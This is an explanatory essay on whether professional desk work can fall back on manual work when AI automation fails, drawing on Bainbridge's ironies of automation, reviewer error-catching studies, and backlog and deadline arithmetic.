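# Whether knowledge work can fall back on manual work when automation fails

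## Bainbridge's takeover problem and why knowledge work may escape it

When an organisation automates a task, it usually keeps some people to step in when the automation fails. Researchers in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, have long examined how well people can do this. Most of their research concerns aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, but they have recently extended it to offices, where AI systems do a growing share of the writing, programming and analysis that professionals used to do.

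In a *manual takeover*, a person takes control of a process that is still running when its automation fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot disengages. In a *manual fallback*, people do the automation's usual work without it, well enough and soon enough to be useful, as when an accountant prepares a tax return by hand because the software is down. The findings on takeover are discouraging, but they may hardly apply to desk work, because a half-finished tax return, unlike an aircraft, stays where it is while somebody works out what went wrong.

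The classic account of takeover is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In a 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Barry Strauch, a retired member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016, about three times as many as had cited the best-known earlier paper on flight-deck automation.

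### The operator's remaining work

Operators in a process plant, which makes something like steel, paper or a chemical, watch readings such as temperature and pressure from a control room and adjust the plant to keep them near their targets. Automation gives the adjusting to a controller. Bainbridge observed that designers who see the operator as the unreliable part of the system automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator must monitor the controller and, if it is not working, call someone more experienced or take over.

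Operators who take over from automation need manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find the fault. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level of output to another. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. The skill of judging how much to adjust the controls and when fades without use, so an expert who has long been monitoring an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. The expert then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

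A cruise ship accident that Strauch describes closely followed this pattern. The captain and a senior officer had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. They noticed the ship wandering, widened the steering limits to silence the alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate. When the turns grew worse, he switched to manual steering, as operators in his position generally learn to do. His corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard, and the captain had to run back to the bridge to steady it.

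Diagnosis depends on knowing how the plant behaves. People recall this knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn it mainly by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute without practice. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day ran as well as they did because former manual operators were monitoring them, and that later recruits would never have the same skill.

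An operator taking over also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators in manual control have already worked out things about the process, including what it will probably do next and what they will have to do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and has to either act on very little information or wait until they have been able to check and think.

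Operators may not notice the failure. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. An automatic controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

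### How much time a failure allows

Bainbridge did not think all of this equally serious everywhere. The right remedy in a given case depends, she wrote, on the size and complexity of the process, the rate at which it changes, the speed and frequency of failures, the variability of the product and the environment, how simple and cheap it is to shut down, and the qualities of the operator. When she turns to takeover itself, time and the cost of stopping do most of the work:

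| What the failure allows | What Bainbridge advises |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut the process down automatically |
| The process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening | Manual shutdown is usable |
| The failure is fast, but leaves time for a practised reaction | "Buy time" with manual responses, overlearned through frequent practice on a realistic simulator |
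| The response needs more separate actions than a person can make in the time | Automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning, as in some nuclear reactors | Install a reliable automatic response at whatever cost; if none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, do not build the plant |

The takeover problem is worst in the middle of this range, when people can't simply stop the process (Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight) and have some time to act but not enough to catch up. No person could help in the cases at the bottom of the table, and those at the top don't require a quick response.

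Bainbridge writes in her conclusion that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers", but that they are less effective when time is short. A defender of office work would most like to quote the first point, but it is partly a joke, referring to the researchers whose ingenious displays and decision aids she has just reviewed. Her one example of unhurried problem solving is therefore knowledge work, but those researchers were doing what they did every day. Their ingenuity is no evidence of how well people can solve problems in a job they handed over to a machine years earlier.

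### The reply on behalf of knowledge work

The reply can be put in four steps:

1. The takeover problem depends on a short window. The person must act before they have had time to recover the skill, and the picture of the situation, that the task requires.
2. No physical process sets the pace of most professional work.
3. So when the automation fails, people can stop the work and redo it by hand, only more slowly.
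4. So the takeover problem does not carry over to most professional work.

Bainbridge would probably accept much of this. Premise 1 fits what she says about the current state of the plant. The operators who came in early had no problem of this kind, because they had their half hour, and an accountant who spends a morning with a client's file before touching it is in the same position. It fits her account of skill less well. More time lets a rusty expert look things up and correct mistakes, but by her own account knowledge of a process comes from using it and seeing the results, and a person who never did the work does not acquire that knowledge by having until Friday. (Her remedy was regular hands-on practice, on the plant or on a simulator.)

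Bainbridge does not discuss offices, but premise 2 is consistent with a distinction she makes between people who consult a computer database under no time pressure and people whose decisions "are paced by a dynamic system". She says the second situation raises special problems.

Premise 3 combines a claim about stopping work with a claim about redoing it by hand. Bainbridge endorses only the first, preferring to shut down wherever that is simple and cheap. Nothing in her paper supports the second. A steel plant that has shut down makes no steel until it restarts. The office equivalent is *deferral*, which means leaving work such as tax returns undone until the automation is working again. Premise 3 holds only if enough people are able to do the work by hand and have enough time for it. Someone must also notice the failure before the work can be stopped.

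There is another reason to be cautious about assuming that people can redo the work by hand. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) distinguish work as planners imagine it from work as people actually do it, and hold that the two always differ. "We would just do it by hand" describes imagined work until somebody tries it.

The first two premises and the claim about stopping support a narrower conclusion than the fourth step, namely that many professionals avoid the emergency that Bainbridge's operators face. It is still unclear whether they can also fall back on manual work.

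### Whether desk work is slow

Some evidence from AI-assisted work favours premise 2. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), found that its participants did little monitoring in real time. Much of their oversight consisted of setting limits and instructions before the agent started and reviewing the result after it finished, whereas control-room operators monitor a process as it runs. However, the study notes that other researchers see real-time monitoring as a growing challenge.

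Financial trading does not fit this argument easily, because it is office work but runs faster than any chemical plant. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, point out that chemistry and physics limit the speed of some industrial processes, and that runways limit how many aircraft can land. Automated trading had few comparable limits. A person takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a light or a sound, while the fastest trades at the time took around 10 microseconds, so a system could make tens of thousands of trades before its supervisor could react. Traders could check what the system had done only late and in outline.

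On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital switched on new trading software and lost $440 million in the forty-five minutes before staff stopped it. The cause is still in some doubt. In the explanation that Baxter and Cartlidge find most convincing, the firm had released its test software along with the new program. The test software could not report profit and loss, so the traders saw no sign that anything was wrong. Engineers would call a wrong result that gives no such sign a *silent error*.

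This weakens the inference from premise 2 to premise 3. The absence of a physical process removes one source of urgency, but also a natural limit on how much damage a system can do before anyone reacts. The markets' response to an earlier failure is close to Bainbridge's own advice. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index fell 600 points in five minutes, prices steadied only after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Trading can now stop with little harm because people built in such pauses, including later rules on American exchanges that halt trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moves more than 10 per cent within five minutes.

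High-frequency trading is unusual because most office work doesn't happen in microseconds, but it shows that "office work" is too broad a category for premise 2. An AI agent that drafts a contract leaves a document for someone to read, while one with permission to send payments or change a live database is closer to high-frequency trading.

### Pressure that people create

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a two-part essay on AI agents in white-collar work, Uwe Friedrichsen acknowledges that office workers usually do not face the time pressure of an industrial operator, who may have only seconds to prevent an accident. But he gives two reasons why time pressure arises in office work anyway.

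His first reason is expected productivity. Companies buy AI to get work done faster than people can do it. If a person has to check the output, that person must understand it at the same superhuman rate, or the work slows to human speed and the gain disappears. His second reason is that most companies keep their staff in a state of urgency and scarcity. He argues that stress narrows thinking, which helps in a quick reaction but hurts in the slow analysis that a subtle mistake requires. Given both pressures and the possibility that a missed error leads to something like a major security breach, he finds the office "not that far away" from the control room, though he tells readers to ask how strict the time limits are in their own case.

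*Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) supports the claim about expectations. System administrators in the study reported that the speed of AI-assisted work quickly became the normal speed. Managers expected jobs that used to take months to be done in a fraction of the time, colleagues who worked without AI looked slow, and participants felt slow when they did a task by hand. These reports describe how work feels and do not show that anyone failed at a manual task. But they suggest that "only more slowly" in premise 3 may be a larger concession than it looks.

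Still, Friedrichsen's first argument is mainly about checking the AI's output while it is running. If a reviewer reads at human speed, the company loses its speed-up, which is a different kind of harm from a reactor accident. When the AI is down, there is no superhuman output to keep up with. His second argument does apply to the fallback, since hurried people redo work badly, but managers create the hurry he describes and could relax it, whereas nobody can give a pilot more time in an emergency. How far organisations can relax their deadlines depends on who is waiting for the work, and that varies a good deal more than his essay allows for.

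Friedrichsen's remarks on skill are harder to answer because they apply even without time pressure. He writes that he now programs less often than he would like, looks up many things he once knew by heart, and takes much longer on a task than when he programmed daily. Taken alone, this anecdote supports the view that people can fall back on manual work, since he can still program, only more slowly. But he expects people who only supervise to keep losing skill until they have to start from scratch on some tasks, and he expects their successors never to have had the skill. He gives no measurements of how fast this happens.

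He is also persuasive about the difficulty of noticing errors. In a common arrangement, an agent writes a plan and a person approves it before anything happens. The plans often run to more than fifty or a hundred lines of confident text, and sometimes to several hundred. Because most of them are fine, reviewers miss the occasional bad step deep in a plan, even though they can take as long as they like. This is Bainbridge's vigilance problem, which has little to do with the speed of the process.

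### How later authors treat the difference in timing

Most later writers who apply Bainbridge's argument to AI pay little attention to timing. Strauch holds that her ironies apply to all automated systems that involve people, although he notes her advice to shut a process down where that does no harm. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz say there are clear parallels between her operators and people who work with AI. In their passage on "the takeover challenge", they move from a Boeing 747 falling 30,000 feet to cruise control in cars and then to AI systems in general, without considering whether the user of a writing assistant faces any similar urgency. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) applies the same ironies to designers of user interfaces.

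Some of these authors attribute the difficulty to something other than speed, so this may not be an oversight. Mica Endsley argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the old problems remain as long as people have to correct the system's deficiencies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the critical cases as rare events and situations that demand deep familiarity, for which automation leaves people least prepared. A rare case is just as unfamiliar when there is no time pressure. The evidence for this position is weak, because the accidents Endsley cites all involve running processes, in aviation, power grids and oil drilling. Extending the argument to desk work therefore relies on a shared psychological mechanism rather than a record of comparable failures.

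The best case for taking the mechanism seriously is a slow accident, the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. For more than 17 hours, Strauch recounts, the operators thought the alarms indicated column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline crosses uneven ground. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, for almost an hour and a half in all, which forced more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in agreed with the diagnosis. The operators realized their mistake when a company employee at the site told them what had happened. By then more than 800,000 gallons had spilled, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion.

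Seventeen hours is a very long time by the standards of Bainbridge's paper, but it did not help because everyone in the room believed they already understood the problem. Unlike an accountant, the operators had to manage a live pipeline throughout, and one accident can't show how often such failures happen. Still, it is evidence against a strong reading of premise 1, in which enough time would make the takeover problem go away.

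*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to adapting the argument to office work, though it does not discuss the difference in takeover time either. In its version, the harm is lost productivity. People who used to produce work now evaluate it, often without the understanding they would have gained by producing it, and the system generates more than they can properly check. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adopts the same account of knowledge workers who have become verifiers. Simkute and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers using the coding assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. That assistant was far weaker than present ones, so the result is probably out of date.

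Another study in their review bears directly on premise 3. Manufacturing designers who struggled with an AI design tool sometimes accepted results they disliked, sometimes improvised a workaround, and sometimes dropped the tool and did the work by hand. A pilot cannot abandon the aircraft in this way, so to that extent the reply is right about desk work. But these designers were still learning the tool and had not spent years letting it design for them.

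## What a manual fallback is and what it requires

The designers who dropped their AI tool and did the work by hand carried out a manual fallback if they delivered something usable while somebody still wanted it. A translator who finishes translating a speech by hand two days after the speaker gave it has done manual work, but the event organiser had no fallback. A fallback's result can be plainer or less consistent than what the automation produces, as long as the people who depend on it can use it.

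Suppose the system an insurer uses to assess claims stops working. If the staff assess the claims themselves, they are falling back on manual work. If they leave the claims until the system returns, they are deferring. If they assess only the claims of people whose homes are uninhabitable, they are falling back on manual work for those claims, deferring the others, and offering a reduced service overall. If they send all the claims to another company's AI, customers get their decisions, but the insurer doesn't learn whether its own staff could have made them. None of these responses is a takeover, because a takeover requires the system to be still running.

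Correcting a machine's draft is harder to tell apart from manual work, because the person still handles the same documents every day. But the automation still does part of the work, and the time someone takes to correct a draft is a poor guide to how long they would need without one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would spend writing their own. Doctors for whom this is true would lose no time if the drafts stopped, but a claims handler who approves in ten minutes what used to take a team all week would need far longer without the automation.

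### How the automation fails, and for how long

An outage is the easiest failure to plan for because everybody notices it and the office can decide what to do. In other cases the system runs but its output is visibly wrong, as when the columns of a budget do not add up or a summary describes another client. People can then switch to manual work, though they may spend the morning trying new prompts first because the system is still running. When the error is silent, such as a plausible but wrong figure in a well-written report, nobody has a reason to switch, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

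The requirements also depend on how long the automation is unavailable. In an outage of a few hours, an office can usually defer most of its work, and the people already on duty have to deal with whatever can't wait. If the supplier closes or a regulator bans the system, the staff must take over all the work permanently, although the firm may have months to hire and train people. An office with two veterans who can handle the urgent cases for an afternoon is therefore ready for an outage, but not for the permanent loss of the system.

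### Six conditions

For people to replace the automation in a given case, six things have to be true:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. People can reach the inputs and records without the failed system.
3. Somebody knows how to do the work, including any steps the software performed without the staff realising it.
4. Enough such people are available.
5. They finish before the result loses its value.
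6. The organisation can bear the cost.

Some of these requirements can make up for others. A firm with a distant deadline needs fewer people, and a firm with money can sometimes hire the people it lacks. But adding skilled people doesn't help if nobody can open the records they need.

If a law firm's contract-review system goes down on a Friday afternoon with one review due on Monday, everyone notices. The contract is an email attachment, and a lawyer who reads contracts for a living can review it over the weekend. Cases like this make it plausible that knowledge work can fall back on manual work. The fallback is harder if the client is buying a company and there are two hundred contracts, or if the only list of terms the client will accept is inside the system.

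Suppose an accountant finds in March that a tax return the firm filed in January claimed a deduction the client was not entitled to. Redoing the return by hand is simple, and the corrected version is useful even if the client now owes interest. But the firm could not use the two months in between to correct the return, because nobody knew it was wrong. If the software misread a rule, any other client's return that depends on that rule is probably wrong too, and the firm won't know until somebody checks.

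If AI agents wrote a program that no employee has read, and the agents become unavailable, the program keeps running. The company can defer changes to it unless one is urgent, for instance because someone has found a security hole. An employee can open the source code, but has to understand it for the first time while the hole is open. Programmers in studies that Simkute and colleagues review said errors were harder to see in generated code than in code they had written. The company also can't assume that tests will alert it to faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by instructing an AI, reports that AI-written tests often run and pass but detect faults less well than tests written by people. Employees could in principle write the whole program again, which would count as a manual fallback if the company could survive the wait.

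On a live support line, an answer can lose its value within minutes. If the AI that takes the calls goes silent, the failure is obvious, and former call handlers may remember the work well, but enough of them must be available at that moment. Staff can defer a billing question by offering to call back, but a callback is little use to someone stranded on a motorway. One failure can also require both a takeover and a fallback. An employee who picks up a call that the AI dropped halfway has to take over without knowing what the caller has already heard, and the calls that come in afterwards need a fallback.

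### Noticing that something is wrong

Noticing the failure is the first of the six conditions listed, and it also has to happen first, because nobody starts a fallback until they know the automation has failed. An invented example shows how little the other five conditions help if nobody notices the failure.

Suppose a firm's AI system produces 1,000 documents, and five contain a serious error that isn't obvious. An employee takes an hour to write a document by hand and 15 minutes to review one. Rewriting the five bad documents would take only five hours, but nobody knows which five they are, and reviewing all 1,000 would take 250 hours. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, they find three and miss two. Even fifty more employees who could rewrite a document perfectly would not fix those two, because the firm would not know that any errors remained.

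This example's ratio of reviewing time to writing time is about right. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, experts estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, or 27 per cent as long. But the example's catch rate of 60 per cent is probably too high.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave human resources managers five job descriptions and finance managers five budgets, with errors built in, and 20 minutes to review as many of the documents as they could. They told some managers that the drafts were written by an AI tool, others by an "AI employee", and the rest by a human employee. Of the 813 managers in the final sample, 713 submitted their reviews. In companies without AI agents on the organisation chart, managers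 who believed that an AI tool had written the drafts caught 42 per cent of the errors, and 71 per cent of the problems they flagged were real. Managers who thought a human had written the same drafts did about equally well, so most of the difficulty seems to come from having to review someone else's document.

The managers were also poor judges of their own reviews. Nearly all of them (98 per cent in the comparison group) wanted a second reviewer when it cost nothing. Only 45 per cent asked for one when the researchers paid those who asked after catching fewer than half the errors and penalised those who asked after catching most. The managers' choices matched how well they had done 58 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. A firm that relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure would therefore miss many of the cases that most need a second look.

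*EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar catch rate among experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted, and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They did better with larger errors, catching 29 per cent of those two points off and 55 per cent of those four points off. False alarms also add to the manual work. If the reviewers in the invented example objected to 10 per cent of the good documents, they would set aside about 100 of them along with the three bad ones, and the rewriting would grow from five hours to about a hundred.

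Errors are also much rarer in the invented example than in these experiments. Every document that Wiles and colleagues handed out contained errors, whereas the firm's reviewers read 199 sound documents for each bad one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), in which people sorted images of blood cells, describes a well-documented "prevalence effect", in which people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rarer. So as an AI system improves, its remaining errors may become harder for a person to catch.

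Reviewers sometimes do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. This is probably close to the easiest case, because errors in those notes were common and a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense. All these figures should be treated with caution, because controlled studies of how people review AI output mostly use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out. Employees may read more carefully when they are accountable for the document, or less carefully when they have already reviewed dozens that week.

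Workplace records show that silent errors get past professionals, but not how often. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, reports that a public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases with fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026, from more than 40 countries. In one case, a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool were found to be fictitious. People with expertise in AI can miss these errors too. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University professor who develops AI for healthcare, used an AI tool to polish a paper and learned that it had inserted an invented reference when the journal asked him about it. These records cover only errors that somebody eventually caught, so they can't be used to count the errors nobody has caught or those a careful reader removed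 before the work was submitted.

### Whether slow work allows slow checking

A defender of knowledge work can object that the managers were rushed, with about four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five. If nothing physical sets the pace of office work, including checking, a firm that worries about silent errors can check more slowly.

A model in Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes it possible to work out what slower checking would buy. Lijo borrows a rule from search theory: as long as an error remains unfound, each further minute of looking has the same chance of turning it up. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors in 15 minutes has a κ of about 16 minutes, and would catch 60 per cent of the remainder in the next 15. For the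 1,000 documents, this gives:

| Review time per document | Total review time | Errors found, on average | Errors missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 hours | 4.9 | 0.1 |

On these assumptions the objection is correct, but an hour's review takes as long as writing the document by hand. The firm loses all the time that the AI saved, as Friedrichsen expects when people review at human speed. Half an hour looks like a fair compromise, but whether a firm will accept it depends on how much damage a missed error does. With five errors in 1,000 documents, Lijo's formula implies that checking is worth doing at all only if a missed error does damage worth more than about 56 hours of work. A wrong liability clause could easily do that much damage, unlike a wrong date in a staff newsletter. If the AI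 improves to one error in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 274 hours. A firm that follows this formula will therefore check less as its AI improves, and will have good reasons for letting some silent errors through.

The rule also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually see the error. This is doubtful when the error is an omission, because a document that leaves out a patient's allergy can still read well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites studies of how often people find omissions. In one, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4 per cent. In another, twelve radiologists had the easier task of finding missing words, and they found between 42 and 92 per cent, with an average of 61.8.

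The paper's own experiments, on AI systems that check medical notes, offer some evidence about how useful extra time is. The researchers measured how often a checker ranked a note with an omission below the same note without it, where chance is 50 per cent. A checker that read the whole note and scored it did this 57 per cent of the time, or 67 per cent when allowed to reason at length. A checker that listed the facts in the consultation and looked for each one in the note reached 79 per cent without the extra reasoning. People may differ from AI systems, but the result suggests that a slow reader should spend the time listing what ought to be in the document rather than rereading it.

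Other software can do part of this checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is hard to say how much human work the systems would save.

People who have time to check do not always use it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. The teachers, more than 1,300 of them in Greece according to Monash University,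 were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand when they thought it came from the AI. Wiles and colleagues found no such difference on average between AI and human authors, so the effect may depend on the task. Either way, a longer deadline would help only people who already doubted the result, and the pipeline operators in Michigan did not doubt theirs.

Slow checking works best for work like the tax return, which someone can review before the firm files it. The client's receipts show what the figures should be, and a mistake is serious enough to justify the hours. Legal citations are even easier to check, because a reader can look each one up. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Slow checking comes too late on the support line, where the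 caller acts on the answer before anyone can review it.

There may be plenty of time to review a program that nobody has read, but nobody who is able to review it. A reviewer needs much of the knowledge that the work itself requires, and a small finding from medicine suggests that reviewers without it may miss errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented item in 50 AI-drafted notes, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the item, and the least experienced one left it in.

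## Time: deadlines, queues and backlogs

Once an office knows that its automation has failed, it has to decide which work can wait. This can be hard even though no physical process sets the pace of most professional work, because a judge, a client or a growing pile of claims can set it, and the office has to catch up later on whatever it postpones.

### What sets the pace

The pipeline operators in Michigan were dealing with a physical process, and oil kept escaping while they misread the alarms. Some desk work is also tied to a physical process, but less directly. A scan doesn't change while it waits overnight for a radiologist, but the patient may be bleeding.

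When work has a fixed deadline, a delay does no harm as long as enough time remains to finish. A law firm with an appeal due on Friday loses nothing by ignoring it on Monday, but may lose the case if it files on Saturday. How long the firm can wait for its software to be repaired therefore depends on how long the job takes by hand. Suppose accountants need one day to close the month's accounts with their software and six days without it, and the software fails eight days before the deadline. They can wait two days for a repair. After that, they have to start by hand or risk missing the deadline by relying on the supplier's promise to fix the software by the next day.

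If the same accountants usually start three days before the deadline because the software needs only one day, an outage on the morning they start leaves them too little time to do the accounts by hand. The software's speed has led them to start later, which uses up the time that a manual fallback would need.

Insurance claims, support requests and test results keep arriving whether or not anyone is working on them. An outage can cause trouble even if none of them is urgent, because each day's arrivals add to the backlog. Some work has nobody waiting for it, such as a programmer's private project of tidying old code. The reply is plainly right about such work, but little paid work is like this, because somebody usually wants the result, even if they haven't set a deadline.

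In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory of accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguishes between tight and loose coupling, which is useful for comparing these cases. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers included them. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay the work, change the order or try another method, and substitutes are often available by chance. Perrow's example is a university, where another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. He also classes the post office as loosely coupled, and nuclear plants and aircraft as tightly coupled.

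Coupling is separate from complexity in his theory. A dam is easy to understand but tightly coupled, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. So we can't judge whether professional work can wait by how intricate it is.

| What sets the pace | Examples | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A physical process | Pipeline control, an urgent scan | Tight, because harm grows while people wait |
| A fixed deadline | Court filings, month-end accounts | Loose at first, then tight once the time left is no more than the job takes by hand |
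| A queue of arriving cases | Claims, support requests, routine test results | Anywhere in between, depending on how long a case can wait and how much spare capacity the office has |
| Only the worker | Tidying old code | Loose |

Tasks in the same workplace can differ in how long they can wait. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, hospitals are the only health care organisations that would count as tightly coupled. That may be right for whole organisations, but it is too coarse for deciding what to do in an outage, because a hospital can leave a routine letter to a family doctor until the next day but not a dangerous blood result.

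Perrow also counts banking and financial systems as tightly coupled, although no physical process drives them, and what happened at Knight Capital fits this view. The fact that nothing physical sets the pace of office work matters mainly for the first item in his list, whether the work can wait. Office work that can wait can still become tightly coupled in other ways. If no one on staff knows how to assess a claim without the software, the office has only one method. A firm that has cut its staff to what the automated process needs, as cost pressure encourages, has no slack. Perrow observes that tight coupling may be necessary for the lowest costs and highest throughput, so a firm can become more tightly coupled without anyone making a mistake.

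### How a backlog grows and clears

A *backlog* is work that has arrived and that nobody has done yet. Suppose *a* cases arrive each day and the staff can do *m* a day without the automation, which is their *manual capacity*. If *m* is smaller than *a*, the backlog grows by a − m cases a day, and an outage of *T* days leaves (a − m)T cases. When the automation returns, the office can do *c* cases a day. New cases keep arriving, so *a* of those *c* only keep pace with them, and the backlog shrinks by c − a a day. The number of days the office needs to clear it is

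(a − m)T / (c − a).

If an insurer receives 100 claims a day and its staff can process 40 by hand, its *manual coverage* (manual capacity divided by the work that arrives in the same period) is 40 per cent. After a five-day outage, 300 claims are waiting. If the office can process 120 a day once automation is restored, the backlog shrinks by 20 a day and takes 15 days to clear. If the staff can process only 10 a day by hand, 450 claims are waiting after the outage and the backlog takes 22.5 days to clear.

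Spare capacity after the outage matters as much as manual capacity during it. If 100 new claims arrive each day, an office that can process 120 a day clears a backlog of 300 in 15 days. At 110 a day it needs 30 days, and at exactly 100 it never clears the backlog. Matching capacity closely to normal demand is efficient in normal weeks, but it leaves little room to catch up after an outage.

The outage is less bad for each claimant than these figures suggest. If the insurer takes the oldest claims first, nobody in the example waits more than three days for their turn when staff process 40 claims a day during the outage, or more than five when they process none. The backlog lasts for weeks because new claims keep joining the queue as staff clear the old ones, though the queue gets shorter.

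Staff can process urgent claims before older ones. Suppose 15 of each day's claims are urgent. Staff who can process 40 claims a day by hand can finish all the urgent ones on the day they arrive, while staff who can process only 10 leave five urgent claims undone each day, or 25 by the end of the outage. Many offices therefore need only enough manual capacity to keep up with urgent work, and manual coverage of 15 or 20 per cent may be enough. Somebody still has to find the urgent claims, which takes time if the failed system used to sort them.

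The formula assumes that every case arrives once and stays until someone deals with it. In practice, the backlog shrinks when callers give up and grows when they ring again to ask what has happened. Manual work may also create more work later. If the insurer has to enter its 200 manually assessed claims into the restored system, and each takes a quarter of the usual effort, the extra work equals 50 more claims, or another two and a half days of catching up.

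### When waiting beats working by hand

So far the restored system has been only slightly faster than the rate at which claims arrive. AI systems often have far more room than that. If the restored system can do 600 claims a day, it gains 500 a day on the backlog:

| Claims done by hand each day | Backlog after five days | Days to clear it at 120 a day | Days to clear it at 600 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
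| 40 | 300 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 450 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 1 |

With the faster system, an insurer that processes no claims by hand clears its backlog of 500 in a day. Five days of manual work by the whole team would shorten that by less than half a day. The 200 claimants whose cases the staff handled would hear sooner, but if none of them needed an earlier answer, the staff could have spent the week on other work.

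This favours knowledge work, but for a different reason than the reply gives. Nobody needs to do the work by hand, because the machine is fast enough to catch up after the outage, so waiting does little harm. The insurer would get through this outage just as well if none of its staff could assess a claim.

Deferring work is no longer the better choice when a deadline falls during the outage. If an appeal is due on the third day and the system returns on the fifth, the firm needs someone who can write the appeal without it, however fast the system works once it is back.

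Human review is the other exception. If reviewing a claim takes 27 per cent as long as assessing it by hand, the ratio from GDPval, staff who can assess 40 claims a day by hand can review about 148. If a person must review every claim, the insurer can process only about 148 a day once the software is back, however fast it runs. With new claims still arriving, it then needs more than ten days to clear a backlog of 500 and about six to clear 300, so assessing 40 a day by hand during the outage saves about four days.

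By the same ratio, staff who can process only 10 claims a day by hand can review about 37 a day. Since 100 claims arrive every day, the staff could not have been reviewing them all before the outage. The office can clear its backlog in a day only by accepting most of the results without review, along with any silent errors in them.

Even 148 a day may be too hopeful, because it assumes people can review at full speed for more than a week. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 1,500 workers. Those who monitored AI closely reported 14 per cent more mental effort and 19 per cent more information overload than those whose work with AI was less demanding. Workers with the acute exhaustion that the researchers named "AI brain fry" made major errors 39 per cent more often than other workers. A survey can't show that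 monitoring caused the errors, because people in difficult jobs may both monitor more and make more errors. But a manager who plans to clear a backlog by having everyone review faster should expect more mistakes.

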